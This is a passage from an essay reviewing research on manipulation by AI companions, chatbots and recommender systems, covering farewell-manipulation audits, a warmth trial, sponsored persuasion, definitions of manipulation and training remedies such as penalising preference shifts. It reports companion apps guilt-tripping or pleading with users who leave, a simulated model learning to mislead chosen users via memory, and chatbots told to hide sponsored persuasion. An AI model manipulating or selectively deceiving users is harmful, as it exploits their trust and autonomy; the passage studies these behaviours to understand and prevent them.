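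The clearest result is that people became surer they were right. That belief may by itself explain their reluctance to apologise. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from the other chatbot persuading people that they had been at fault. The word "dependence" in the title overstates what the study measured, which was trust and a stated intention to return, both after a single conversation.

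### Saying goodbye to a companion

AI companions are chatbots built for lasting, personal relationships. Companies earn money from them through subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they gain when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied the moment when a user says goodbye, which clearly signals to the company that the user is about to leave. Users said goodbye in between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations across three sets of real chatbot conversations, and the share could exceed half in long conversations.

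Researchers tested six popular apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye. Two of the researchers classified 374 of the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, or 37.4 per cent, as emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness service run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

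The next experiment tested whether such replies keep people chatting. 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot the researchers had built. They then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

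| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to quit (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at something more to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to hold the user back physically | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
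| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads not to be abandoned | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one, though the longest average stay was only about a minute and a half. De Freitas and colleagues' headline figure is an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but people who got the neutral reply sent less than a quarter of a message on average, so almost any response would look large by comparison.

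Statistical tests linked the extra messages to anger in all five groups, and also to curiosity when the companion hinted at something more. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In a sample of people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, including one who told a companion playing a captor to try again after eight in the evening.

The backlash depended on the tactic. Pleading and pretending to restrain the user made people more likely to say that they would quit, warn others and hold the company liable. Pressing for an answer made them more likely to say that they would quit and warn others. Hinting at something more kept people longest and caused no significant backlash on any measure, although readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only engagement and complaints would therefore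 have good reason to keep using it.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the apps did not learn their tactics by trying many replies and keeping the ones that delayed departure most. If they had, the hint should have become the most common tactic. Complaints about leaving too soon were twice as common in the apps, although they worked less well in the experiment. The companions may instead be imitating clingy characters from fiction, or following a personality that somebody wrote for them. Several of the apps offer characters made by users, and the researchers picked popular ones at random. The audit does not establish whether the tactics come from the designers, the training or the characters.

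None of this research measured whether participants' preferences changed or whether they became attached. Most participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes, and in another experiment the hint worked just as well after five.

### A month of conversation

Attachment takes longer to study. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the same language model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied the warmth in even steps by adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal calculations. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the relationship. Another 1,506 people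 had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had fallen to 4 points, partly because people liked the cold versions more than they had at first. A company that collected ratings only from first conversations would therefore overestimate how much people would keep liking a warm chatbot.

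Attachment didn't fade in the same way. People with warm versions reported about 6 points more sadness when conversations ended, and the gap widened over the month. Much of the rise came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Across all versions, 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one. Gunschera and colleagues had found little sign of such a split among TikTok users, but they measured wanting by effort, whereas Kirk and colleagues used reported sadness.

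The trial also measured how inclined people were to seek AI companionship in future, which is close to a preference. After a month, people with warm versions were about 6 points more inclined to do so, adjusting for their inclination at the start. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. The month-long result is the best evidence among these studies that chatbots can change what people want from chatbots. It falls short of a preference shift as defined earlier, because people also learned over the month what having a warm chatbot is like. People who had used warm versions were also more likely to think that AI seemed conscious, and somewhat more likely to think that it was conscious.

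The effects were strongest at moderate warmth, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model was somewhat less warm than the version that had the most effect.

The warm versions neither helped nor harmed mental health or social life over the month. They lifted people's mood a little straight after each conversation, though this benefit shrank. People assigned to talk about emotional matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those assigned to politics, a very small difference. De Freitas and colleagues cite earlier work in which companions relieved loneliness, so short-term comfort is probably real. The trial suggests that this comfort does little for people in general over four weeks, but it is weak evidence about those who are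 already isolated.

### People who stay for longer

Longer studies follow people who chose to use companions, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained companionship with lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This could be because companions crowd out friends, or because people whose friendships are failing turn to companions. The study corrects statistically for the many participants who dropped out, but this does not replace random assignment.

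Users' accounts support both readings. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), emotional dependence on the AI coincided 25 times with "relational harm", meaning harm to the user from the relationship. The most common forms were dependency (11 times) and negative emotions (10 times). One participant felt sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". This person's loneliness seems to have come before the dependence, though the dependence may have deepened it.

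*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that companions often expressed needs of their own, which made users feel responsible for them. One woman's companion constantly asked her for reassurance that she loved it. When another participant complained of being tired of studying, the companion turned the conversation to its own needs. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) offers a theory of why this could keep people using companions. A companion that comforts a user gives them a reason to come back when they are unhappy. If it also appears to suffer when they leave, they have a reason to stay even when they are well, because leaving feels like neglecting someone.

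The earlier experiment gives this theory little support, since guilt did not explain why people kept talking to Jessie, and they stayed for the shortest time after the pleading reply. But they had no relationship with Jessie to feel guilty about. A fair test would compare the same replies after months of use, ideally with people who had not chosen the companion.

### Memory

Memory lets a chatbot respond to what a user said in earlier conversations, such as remarks about her debts or her divorce, and not only to what she reveals in the current one. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, notes about each user served as this memory, and the model learned in training to use them to choose whom to mislead. The researchers suggest that with memory, a person's own feedback could teach a model harmful behaviour that appears only with that person, where a general test would never find it.

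Evidence from real chatbots is weaker. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants a model that could access their earlier conversations. These participants noticed the memory, which made them see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend but had no effect on their well-being or how much they liked it.

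These findings are compatible. Kirk and colleagues added memory to a model that nobody had trained to exploit it, while the simulated chatbot got better ratings by treating people differently. Memory may do little harm alone but be dangerous when combined with training on each user's approval. No experiment on real people has yet tested this combination.

### Payment for recommendations

An assistant that recommends products may also serve a sponsor's interests. Suppose Ruth asks for a food mixer, and the assistant scores each one by adding the chance that she will be happy with it to the value of any fee from the maker. The best mixer has an 80 per cent chance of pleasing her, and its maker pays no fee. A sponsored one has a 70 per cent chance and a fee worth 0.15 on the same scale, so it scores 0.85 and ranks above the best mixer, which scores 0.80.

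The assistant gives up some approval when it recommends the sponsored mixer to earn the fee. But if it describes that mixer so well that the user is as happy with it as with the one it would otherwise have recommended, at least until she has rated the advice, it earns the fee without losing approval. Payment gives the assistant another reason to change what users want or believe, and ratings discourage this only when users notice it. Memory of the user would help the assistant choose which argument to make, and perhaps when to make it.

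*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment that separates these effects. People choose a book using an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, a chatbot that lists sponsored books first but describes them neutrally, or a chatbot told to persuade people to choose them. In two other versions, the persuasive chatbot either carries a "Sponsored" label and a warning or is told to hide what it is doing. The study records whether people pick a sponsored book, whether they would rather keep it than take a dollar, and whether they notice the persuasion.

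The dollar is useful because it shows whether the person values the book or merely clicked on it. It doesn't show whether the chatbot changed her taste or only told her something about the book, true or false. The researchers also told the chatbot to persuade, so the experiment tests how well paid persuasion works, not whether training on fees would lead a chatbot to persuade.

Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a user request of about thirty words or word fragments defeats sponsored recommendations in twelve language models. But Ruth would have to suspect that she needed to make the request, and a chatbot told to conceal its sponsor would give her less reason to suspect it.

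## When a change of preference is manipulation

A chatbot that conceals its sponsor is easy to object to, but most influence on users is harder to judge because every recommender affects what its users come to want, if only by choosing what they see. A rule against influence would ban all recommenders, so designers and lawmakers need a test for the wrong kind of influence. Three hypothetical users show why such a test is hard to write.

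Daniel pays for a music service and listens to rock. Over six months the service adds some funk to his mix, then jazz-rock, then jazz, because subscribers with broad tastes are less likely to cancel. He doesn't notice that the changes are planned. He now loves jazz and is glad he does.

In the earlier example, Ruth's recommender showed her political videos until she preferred them to baking videos. Suppose political videos also carry higher-paying advertisements. Ruth now watches little besides political videos and has no complaints.

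Mina knows that her video app is habit-forming and can explain what autoplay and the endless feed do to her. Most nights she decides to stop at ten but is still watching at midnight.

I suspect most people would say that Mina has reason to complain and Daniel doesn't, and would be unsure about Ruth. We would need a good reason to accept a test for manipulation that gives different answers.

### How software steers people

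A simple model of choice has a user pick the action *a* with the highest expected value:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) U(s)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*. P(s | a) is how likely she thinks each outcome is if she takes that action, and U(s) is how much she values it. Philosophers and computer scientists who study persuasive software distinguish several ways in which a program can steer her when its own reward depends on what she does:

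- **Coercion** removes actions or attaches conditions to them. She has to sit through an advertisement before she can see the video.
- **Deception** makes her misjudge what an action will bring, as when a headline promises something that the article doesn't contain.
- **Trading** offers her something she values in return for the click, so that both sides gain.
- **Nudging** leaves the options and payoffs alone. It exploits the shortcuts people use instead of the full calculation, such as taking whatever comes first on the list.

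Nudging can help a user, as when a fitness tracker times its reminders well, or harm her, as when a game offers a prize just as she is about to quit.

All of these affect a single choice. Long exposure can also have second-order effects, which are lasting changes in what the user believes or values, even if the program is rewarded only for the immediate click.

Nobody lied to Daniel or Ruth or took options away from them. Each accepted a long series of trades, and U changed along the way. The classification therefore treats them alike. It also can't be used to determine whether Ruth gained, because gains are usually measured by U, which changed during the trades.

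### What a machine can intend

Researchers have proposed four criteria for manipulation by AI systems: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, endorses a definition that uses all but harm. Under this definition, a system manipulates people when it behaves as though it were intentionally and covertly acting on an incentive to change them.

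The criterion rules out very little, because all three invented systems have an incentive, and so does nearly any recommender that is scored on engagement and whose users can change.

Requiring intent is supposed to narrow down which changes of preference count as manipulation. A system intends an effect if an observer can make sense of its behaviour as planning how to affect some objective, whatever computation produces that behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adds that intent in this sense doesn't require human-like reasoning, and that the requirement is meant to separate a systematic pattern of manipulation from an accident.

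One way to check is Kasirzadeh and Evans's comparison with a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. In that world, a long-horizon policy would gain nothing by giving up Ruth's early clicks on baking, so the policy that gives them up intends the change in this sense.

But a short-sighted recommender with no intent can narrow Ruth's interests just as much if each click increases her interest in the topic, as in the model by Jiang and colleagues. So intent is more useful for deciding whom to blame and what to repair than for deciding whether something bad happened to her.

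Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) describes a case in which no one intends to manipulate. An A/B test shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen users, and a company can automate the test so that the more effective version goes live without anyone looking at it. A designer who only wanted a good page may end up with one that exploits its visitors. The post presents this as a problem for any theory that requires a manipulator with bad intentions.

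The behavioural definition of intent can cover a page chosen by testing if the page, the test and the rule for picking a winner count as one system. That system keeps whatever raises sales, and would have kept a different page if people had responded differently. But this sets a very low bar for intent, since a bakery that keeps whichever window display sells the most bread would also meet it.

### Hidden influence

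*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. The influence is covert if she is unaware of it and could not easily discover it if she tried. She can take an argument or a threat into account because it is made openly, but manipulation leaves her acting for reasons she can't recognise, perhaps towards ends she would reject.

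Susser and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist who advertises. Putting his contact details on a health website is unlikely to manipulate anybody. But they would call it manipulative to show the advertisement only to people suspected of being depressed, at the hours when those people probably feel worst.

It matters what is hidden. *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens* supports a broad definition of subliminal techniques, which covers cases where a person is unaware of the attempt to influence her, how it works, or its effects on her. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which concerns an interface for exposing manipulation by chatbots, requires the system's objective to be hidden as well. Daniel knows that the service wants him to keep paying, but not that it is broadening his tastes for that purpose. His listening history would show him the drift from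 rock to jazz, but not why the service chose those songs. Ruth is in much the same position, and she also doesn't know that politics pays better.

Mina knows all of it, so on this account nobody is manipulating her.

Several critics reject the requirement that manipulation be covert, which leads to this awkward result. Ashton and Franklin hold that people can be manipulated even when they know it is happening and how it works. Cardiff University's post calls covertness too strict a condition, and cites a study of dark patterns whose title begins "I am definitely manipulated, even when I am aware of it". *Strengthening the EU AI Act* takes the middle position that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation, because more covertness usually means more manipulation, but that relying on it sometimes backfires.

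A defender of the hidden-influence view could reply that Mina's complaint is real but isn't about manipulation. If she can't resist the app, it coerces her, and if she can, she is giving in to temptation. I don't find either description convincing. The app has not removed any of her options. In the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, most people offered a tool for limiting their own use kept using the tool, which suggests that much of this giving in is not what people choose when they think ahead.

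Susser and colleagues' own paper contains a better reply. They point out that people stop noticing familiar technology and attend to what it shows them. Mina can explain autoplay at noon, but at eleven at night she is attending to the video, so the influence is hidden when it works. They also say that merely notifying people that they are targets won't neutralise manipulation. This reply may well be right about Mina, but it stretches "hidden" to cover something she knows perfectly well, and no disclosure could then stop the influence from counting as hidden.

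Daniel's case raises the opposite problem, because the influence on him was covert and, on the behavioural definition, probably intentional. But the music service might not meet the condition about exploiting a weakness. Repeated exposure tends to make people like things more, up to a point, and it is unclear whether that is a weakness in Daniel's decision-making or just how people come to like music. A radio presenter who slips in a little more jazz each week relies on the same tendency, and few of her listeners would feel manipulated.

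But the comparison with the presenter may be too generous to the service. Tarsney, in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, worries about the scale on which language models could manipulate people, and argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than we ordinarily apply to humans. If the same applies to recommendations, the service could be at fault for something we would forgive in the presenter.

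| | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel | Yes, fewer cancellations | Yes, if the service chose songs for where they would lead | Yes | None that he can see |
| Ruth | Yes, clicks and advertising | Yes for a long-horizon policy, no for a short-sighted one | Yes | Depends on the comparison |
| Mina | Yes, longer sessions | Yes, if designers or tests kept the features because they delay leaving | No | Yes, lost sleep and time |

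A test that required all four criteria would count at most Ruth's recommender as manipulative, while a test that required any one of them would count everybody's. Cardiff University's post objects to long lists of criteria because they don't explain what the items have in common and can give designers conflicting goals. Mina's app shows the practical problem. Its makers could address covertness by publishing a full account of every trick it uses, but the app would still keep her awake at midnight.

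### Compared with what?

To say that a system harmed someone by changing her, we need to know how she would have changed anyway. This is the baseline, the course that her preferences would have taken without the influence in question. Let *w* be the chance that Ruth picks politics from a fixed menu. Then

w(after) − w(before) = [w(without) − w(before)] + [w(after) − w(without)]

Only the second bracket is the recommender's doing. Suppose that *w* rises from 0.40 in spring to 0.70 in autumn, and that there is an election in between. If she would have reached 0.55 with no app at all, the recommender accounts for half of the change. But perhaps the fair comparison is with a feed that simply shows the newest videos first, and such a feed would have taken her to 0.65. The recommender then accounts for a sixth of it. These numbers are invented, but the difficulty is real, because "without the system"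 could mean no app, a plainer app or a rival's app, and nobody observes any of them for the same person. (Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as the comparison, a choice that Ashton and Franklin call pragmatic but unsatisfactory.)

Even a perfect baseline would show only what the system caused, not whether the change was bad. Without the app, Ruth might have spent the autumn listening to a brother who believes in conspiracies, and a recommender would not deserve much credit for keeping her on exactly that course. The size of the change doesn't show whether it was bad either. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* uses shifts in belief to measure the effects of manipulation, following earlier work in which AI agents with hidden incentives changed people's beliefs during everyday requests for advice. That makes sense in an experiment where the researchers know that the adviser is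 manipulative, but elsewhere a shift in belief can also come from honest advice, such as a doctor's.

It's tempting to let the user decide. But which user? Suppose that Ruth's enjoyment of an evening's viewing, out of ten, looks like this:

| | Baking | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth in spring | 6 | 4 |
| Ruth in autumn | 5 | 9 |

Moving from baking to politics makes Ruth's evenings two points worse by her spring tastes and four points better by her autumn tastes. If we instead judge each evening by the tastes she had at the time, her score rises from six to nine, which looks like progress.

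Each way of judging a change in preferences has a bad consequence. Judging by the old tastes counts against anything that people learn to love, including much of education. Judging by the new tastes favours whatever produced them. Judging each period of a person's life by the tastes she had at the time rewards a system for giving people strong tastes that are easy to satisfy, which is close to what critics of systems built to maximise engagement fear.

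A person's approval of how their preferences have changed is also weaker evidence than it seems that they weren't manipulated. In the clipboard experiment by Hall and colleagues, many people argued for opinions that the experimenters had swapped in for their own. By autumn, Ruth will have good reasons for watching politics, but she might also have had good reasons for watching whatever else the feed had led her to watch.

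Susser and colleagues avoid much of this by locating the harm in how a person reaches a decision rather than in the outcome. On their view, manipulating someone for his own good still harms him. They imagine a person whose lifelong bad habit vanishes overnight. He would be happy it was gone, but perhaps also confused and suspicious about why. They accept that a benefit can outweigh this harm, for instance if manipulating someone is the only way to save his life, but they expect such cases to be rare.

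So the music service could have manipulated Daniel even if he is glad about the result. Klenk and Hancock (*Autonomy and online manipulation*, 2019) reply to Susser and colleagues that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who says a technology reduces autonomy has to show it empirically. I think they are right, at least about people like Daniel. He can explain what he likes about jazz, and he can stop listening to it. Mina seems to have lost more control over her life than he has, even though she understands exactly what her app does to her.

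### What people want to want

Ashton and Franklin propose asking about meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. They call it a guilty pleasure when someone enjoys a film but wishes she didn't, and a guilty hatred when someone dislikes exercise and dislikes that about himself. People also have wishes about their future tastes. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care how a change comes about, so they may welcome a taste they set out to acquire but resent the same taste if somebody else planted it.

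On this view, a recommender can go wrong by changing someone in a way she didn't want, or by keeping her from a change she did want. The second applies to Mina, who wants to stop wanting the next video and has an app that makes this harder, whether or not it does so secretly. If Daniel had always wished he understood jazz, the service helped him. Ruth could have told us in the spring whether she would mind becoming someone who watches almost nothing but politics.

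The proposal therefore gives sensible answers about all three, which the tests of covertness and intent did not. Another advantage is that people sometimes reveal these wishes through their choices. When a person sets a time limit for tomorrow, for example, that is some evidence of which of tomorrow's desires they want to act on.

Getting users' consent to changes in their preferences would be hard in practice. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict its effects on users could ask them before changing their preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. But no single video turns a user into a political obsessive. A user might agree to each of twelve small steps and object to where they lead, so the system would have to predict the whole path and ask about that. Ashton and Franklin also suggest showing users the preferences the system has inferred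 and letting them correct these. That is easier to build, though it would only catch a change after it had begun.

Many people will also have no answer. If Daniel had never thought about jazz, he had no wish for the service to respect or violate. Stated meta-preferences can also be as unreliable as other stated preferences, since people may say they want to watch more documentaries because it sounds good.

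A deeper objection, which Ashton and Franklin raise themselves, is that a recommender could also change meta-preferences. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, since walking past a fast-food restaurant changes what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. But a serious illness can change such wishes, and how easily a recommender could do so is unknown. If Ruth's feed included many videos saying that responsible citizens follow the news and that baking is a way of hiding from the world, by autumn she might prefer politics and approve of preferring it. A system that checked her meta-preferences at that point would find nothing wrong.

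Asking Ruth about her preferences over her meta-preferences would only raise the same problem again. A more practical answer is to record what she wants before the system has had much chance to influence her, and to hold the system to that. This protects her if the feed has changed her preferences by autumn, but it also binds her to what she wanted in spring, even though she may have changed her mind for good reasons. Asking her again every few months, somewhere outside the app, would be a reasonable compromise. Months of viewing would still influence her answers, but the company would not choose the timing or wording of the questions.

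I think the objection shows that meta-preferences can't be the whole test. They are strongest as evidence when someone expressed them before the change or still holds them despite it. Mina still holds hers, even though her app has had many opportunities to persuade her that she likes being up at midnight.

### Is it bad to be predictable?

Russell worried that algorithms make people more predictable, but that may not be bad in itself. People often narrow their own choices on purpose. Someone who becomes a vegetarian is easier to predict in a restaurant, and someone who takes up the cello seriously may stop listening to most other music, but neither has lost anything they would want back.

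Predictability can still lead to harm. If a company knows when Mina will give in, it can target her at that moment, an advantage it would not have if her evenings were irregular. The harm comes from how the company uses the forecast, since a reminder to go to bed could rely on the same one.

We should also distinguish variety in what a person chooses from variety in what she is offered. If Ruth's feed shows her woodworking videos every week and she always skips them, her viewing is narrow because of her own decisions. But if the feed has stopped showing them, she can't find out whether she has changed her mind. I would count this as a harm even if she is content, because she loses chances to revise her preference, and a preference she has had no chance to revise is poor evidence of what she wants.

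Personalised feeds may also harm society. Susser and colleagues note the argument that such feeds reduce the experiences people share, which could make collective decisions harder. But this harm depends on how much people's choices overlap, which can change differently from the variety in each person's choices. In the Spotify experiment, individuals listened to a narrower range of podcasts while the range across all listeners grew.

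Checking only for lost variety therefore misses a good deal of manipulation. Daniel's listening became broader and probably harder to predict, even though the service was steering him. Pinterest gave extra weight to interests outside users' usual ones because it expected this to bring users back. A regulator who looked only for narrowing would miss both cases and investigate the cellist instead.

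## Designs that remove or limit the incentive

Designers can act against manipulation before anyone agrees on a test for it. They can choose a pattern of preference change that few people would object to, predict how far a new recommender would push users away from it, and penalize the recommender for that distance. Carroll and colleagues developed a method for this in the 2022 paper that Russell cited to the Senate, but they have tested it only on simulated users.

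### Predicting the shift and penalising it

The method has four steps, and a company would carry out all of them before releasing a new policy:

1. **Learn how preferences change.** The company has a record of what it showed each user and what she chose. Engineers train a neural network to estimate her preferences from that record. Nobody can observe preferences to check the estimate, so a fixed formula, the choice model, turns it into a forecast of what she will pick from the next screen. Training adjusts the network until these forecasts match what users picked.
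2. **Simulate the new policy.** Starting from Ruth's real record, the new policy chooses a screen of videos and the network simulates her choice. The engineers add both to her record and repeat. After many runs, they have a range of places where her preferences might end up.
3. **Compare the result with "safe shifts".** These are courses of change that the designers trust not to be especially harmful. Carroll and colleagues use two. In one, Ruth's preferences stay where they started. In the other, they move as they would if the recommender chose at random.
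4. **Penalise the distance.** The engineers train the policy on simulated users and lower its reward as their preferences move away from the safe ones.

Let xₜ be the item that a user chooses at step t, uₜ the preferences that the policy has given her by then, and vₜ the safe preferences. The distance is

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · vₜ]

The dot stands for the multiplication described earlier, which gives an item's value to a person. D is the sum over time of the engagement expected under the induced preferences minus the engagement the same items would bring under the safe preferences.

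Suppose the first number in each list stands for baking and the second for politics, and Ruth picks a purely political video, (0, 1). The feed has left her with preferences of (0.1, 0.9), so the video is worth 0.9 to her. Under safe preferences of (0.6, 0.4), it would be worth 0.4, so that evening adds the difference, 0.5, to the distance.

Ruth's lost interest in baking does not affect this sum. If her preferences had become (0.6, 0.9) instead, the distance would still be 0.5. The formula reflects her increased liking for what the feed shows her, but not any loss of interest in what it no longer shows. The distance can even be negative, since a baking video would contribute 0.1 − 0.6, or −0.5. Carroll and colleagues accept that other measures could replace this one.

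To build the penalty into training, they score each chosen item by the user's current preferences, by her initial ones, and by those she would have had with random recommendations, then average the three scores. The average equals engagement (the score by current preferences) minus a third of its distance from each of the other two scores.

If both safe courses leave Ruth at (0.6, 0.4), the political video now scores (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.57. If Ruth hasn't changed, a baking video scores 0.6 on all three counts, so it wins narrowly. On engagement alone, the political video would have won by 0.9 to 0.6. The penalty weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it, because politics would win again if the feed could raise the value of political videos to Ruth above 1.

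### Results on simulated users

Testing the method properly requires knowing people's true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues used simulated users. Each user's taste is represented as a direction on a circle, and all users start near the same point. In two regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, which lets a recommender earn more from them. The researchers deliberately included these regions to build Russell's mechanism into the simulation. Users also drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy, an assumption adapted from economic theory.

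| Average total value of the chosen items | Short-sighted policy | Long-horizon policy | Long-horizon policy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By users' current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By their preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, before rounding | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

On the summed score, the long-horizon policy did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than the penalised one. The long-horizon policy ended up showing users things that were worth nothing by the tastes they started with (second row). The short-sighted policy pushed users towards the same region, but less strongly.

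The 40 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised policy was trained on the same sum used to evaluate it and the short-sighted policy was not. The first row shows that engagement under the penalised policy was 30 per cent lower than under the unpenalised long-horizon policy and about 8 per cent lower than under the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight expense, but a company that reports a 0.1 per cent gain in watch time as a success would probably disagree.

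All these figures come from training and scoring with full knowledge of how the simulated users worked. A real company would have only the neural network's estimates, so the researchers repeated the exercise with those. The penalised policy did almost as well (15.52), and the network still ranked it above the unpenalised one. But the network estimated the unpenalised policy's score at 7.17, more than twice its true score of 3.36. An engineer relying on these estimates would have chosen correctly between the two policies but could have misjudged whether the unpenalised one was safe enough to release.

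### What the method assumes about people

The choice model matters most because the network uses it to infer preferences from clicks. Carroll and colleagues assume that the more a person values an item, the more likely they are to choose it, according to a known formula. Their estimates held up fairly well when they deliberately used a somewhat wrong formula. But Mina violates the assumption in a more basic way, because she keeps watching at midnight and wishes she didn't. The network would treat her clicks as preferences, so a policy that kept her up every night could look safe if she had clicked that way from the start.

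Real preferences also change for reasons missing from the simulation, such as new beliefs about the world. Carroll and colleagues expect that learning how real preferences change could take much more, and more varied, data. They also chose a setting in which a long-horizon policy would act on its incentive to manipulate, so the results show that the penalty works when the problem exists, but not how often the problem occurs.

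A random feed is used to approximate how preferences would "naturally" develop. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare the policy with a person who could see and take in everything on offer. A random feed removes the recommender's own choices but still reflects the catalogue. If nine in ten uploads are political, about nine in ten items in the "natural" feed will be too, so the general difficulty of choosing a baseline remains.

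The penalty also applies to changes that people welcome, so the music service would be penalised for leading Daniel from rock to jazz even if he was glad of it. Ashton and Franklin make this objection to all the technical remedies, because a causal model of Daniel's listening doesn't show whether he welcomes the change. Carroll and colleagues concede that their method will penalise some harmless policies, but defend this as caution.

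If designers can say which content is harmful, they can try to reduce that harm directly. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues, 2024) models how recommendations change people's interests, including their tendency to consume harmful content, and looks for policies that balance clicks against harm once those interests have settled. In a partly simulated test based on real film data, these policies produced more clicks and less harm than simpler ones. This approach avoids the question of what is natural, but it wouldn't help Ruth, because none of her political videos is harmful on its own.

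### Training that ignores the future

A much easier remedy is to reward the recommender only for the next click during training, so that it has no incentive to give up clicks tonight to change Ruth's preferences.

A system with no incentive to change users' preferences can still narrow their tastes by accident, and an outer loop can bring the hidden incentive back. Krueger and colleagues distinguish such a system from one with an incentive to preserve preferences. They think the first is often better, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet a good argument.

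Short-sighted training also has a drawback for users, because it does not discourage a recommender from showing clickbait that people later resent. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by specialists convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, criticises platforms for pursuing short-term clicks and likes, and calls for recommenders designed for long-term value to users.

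This recommendation appears to contradict that of Carroll and colleagues because the two groups mean different things by "long-term". Carroll and colleagues worry about systems that maximise clicks over a long period, while Moehring and colleagues want systems that leave people better off in the long run. The two aims conflict when a company measures whether people are better off by whether they come back, because a user whose tastes the system has reshaped may come back reliably.

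Krueger and colleagues tried to keep the incentive hidden from the system with a method they call context swapping. For example, ten copies of a recommender might serve ten separate groups of users, with each copy moving to the next group every evening. A copy that makes its group more political loses clicks while doing so, and the copy that serves that group next gets the benefit. When the outer loop of training compares the copies, the one that changed users' preferences therefore scores worse than the one that followed it.

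In the two small tests, one of forecasting and one of cooperation, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, except when there were few learners and they were compared often. With ten learners and a comparison after every round, the unwanted behaviour still appeared up to 20 per cent of the time. Swapping did not work well in the simulated news feed.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran the same news feed simulation and found that swapping copies of the recommender between groups of users eventually made users' interests drift further than they did without swapping. Swapping slowed learning at first, so interests also drifted more slowly and the method looked effective. But moving between groups eventually made the copies more accurate. An accurate recommender shows people their favourite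 topic more often, and in this simulation people come to like whatever they see, which increased the drift. Each copy also returned to its first group after a full cycle, where it could benefit from its earlier effect on those users' interests.

### Rewards that skip the user's preferences

Farquhar and colleagues propose a more exact way to take the benefit away. Their starting point is a diagram of how a recommendation can lead to later clicks, which in a simplified form has two paths:

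recommendation → who keeps using the service → later clicks

recommendation → users' preferences → later clicks

They consider the first path fair, because a service should be able to win loyal users by being good, but they would block the second. They call preferences a "delicate" part of the world, meaning that it is hard to specify what preferences should be and that deliberately influencing them can easily do damage.

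A path-specific objective rewards the system only for effects that travel along the permitted path. For each action *a* that the system might take, the engineers calculate

score(*a*) = expected reward if the system does *a*, while preferences develop as they would have under a default action

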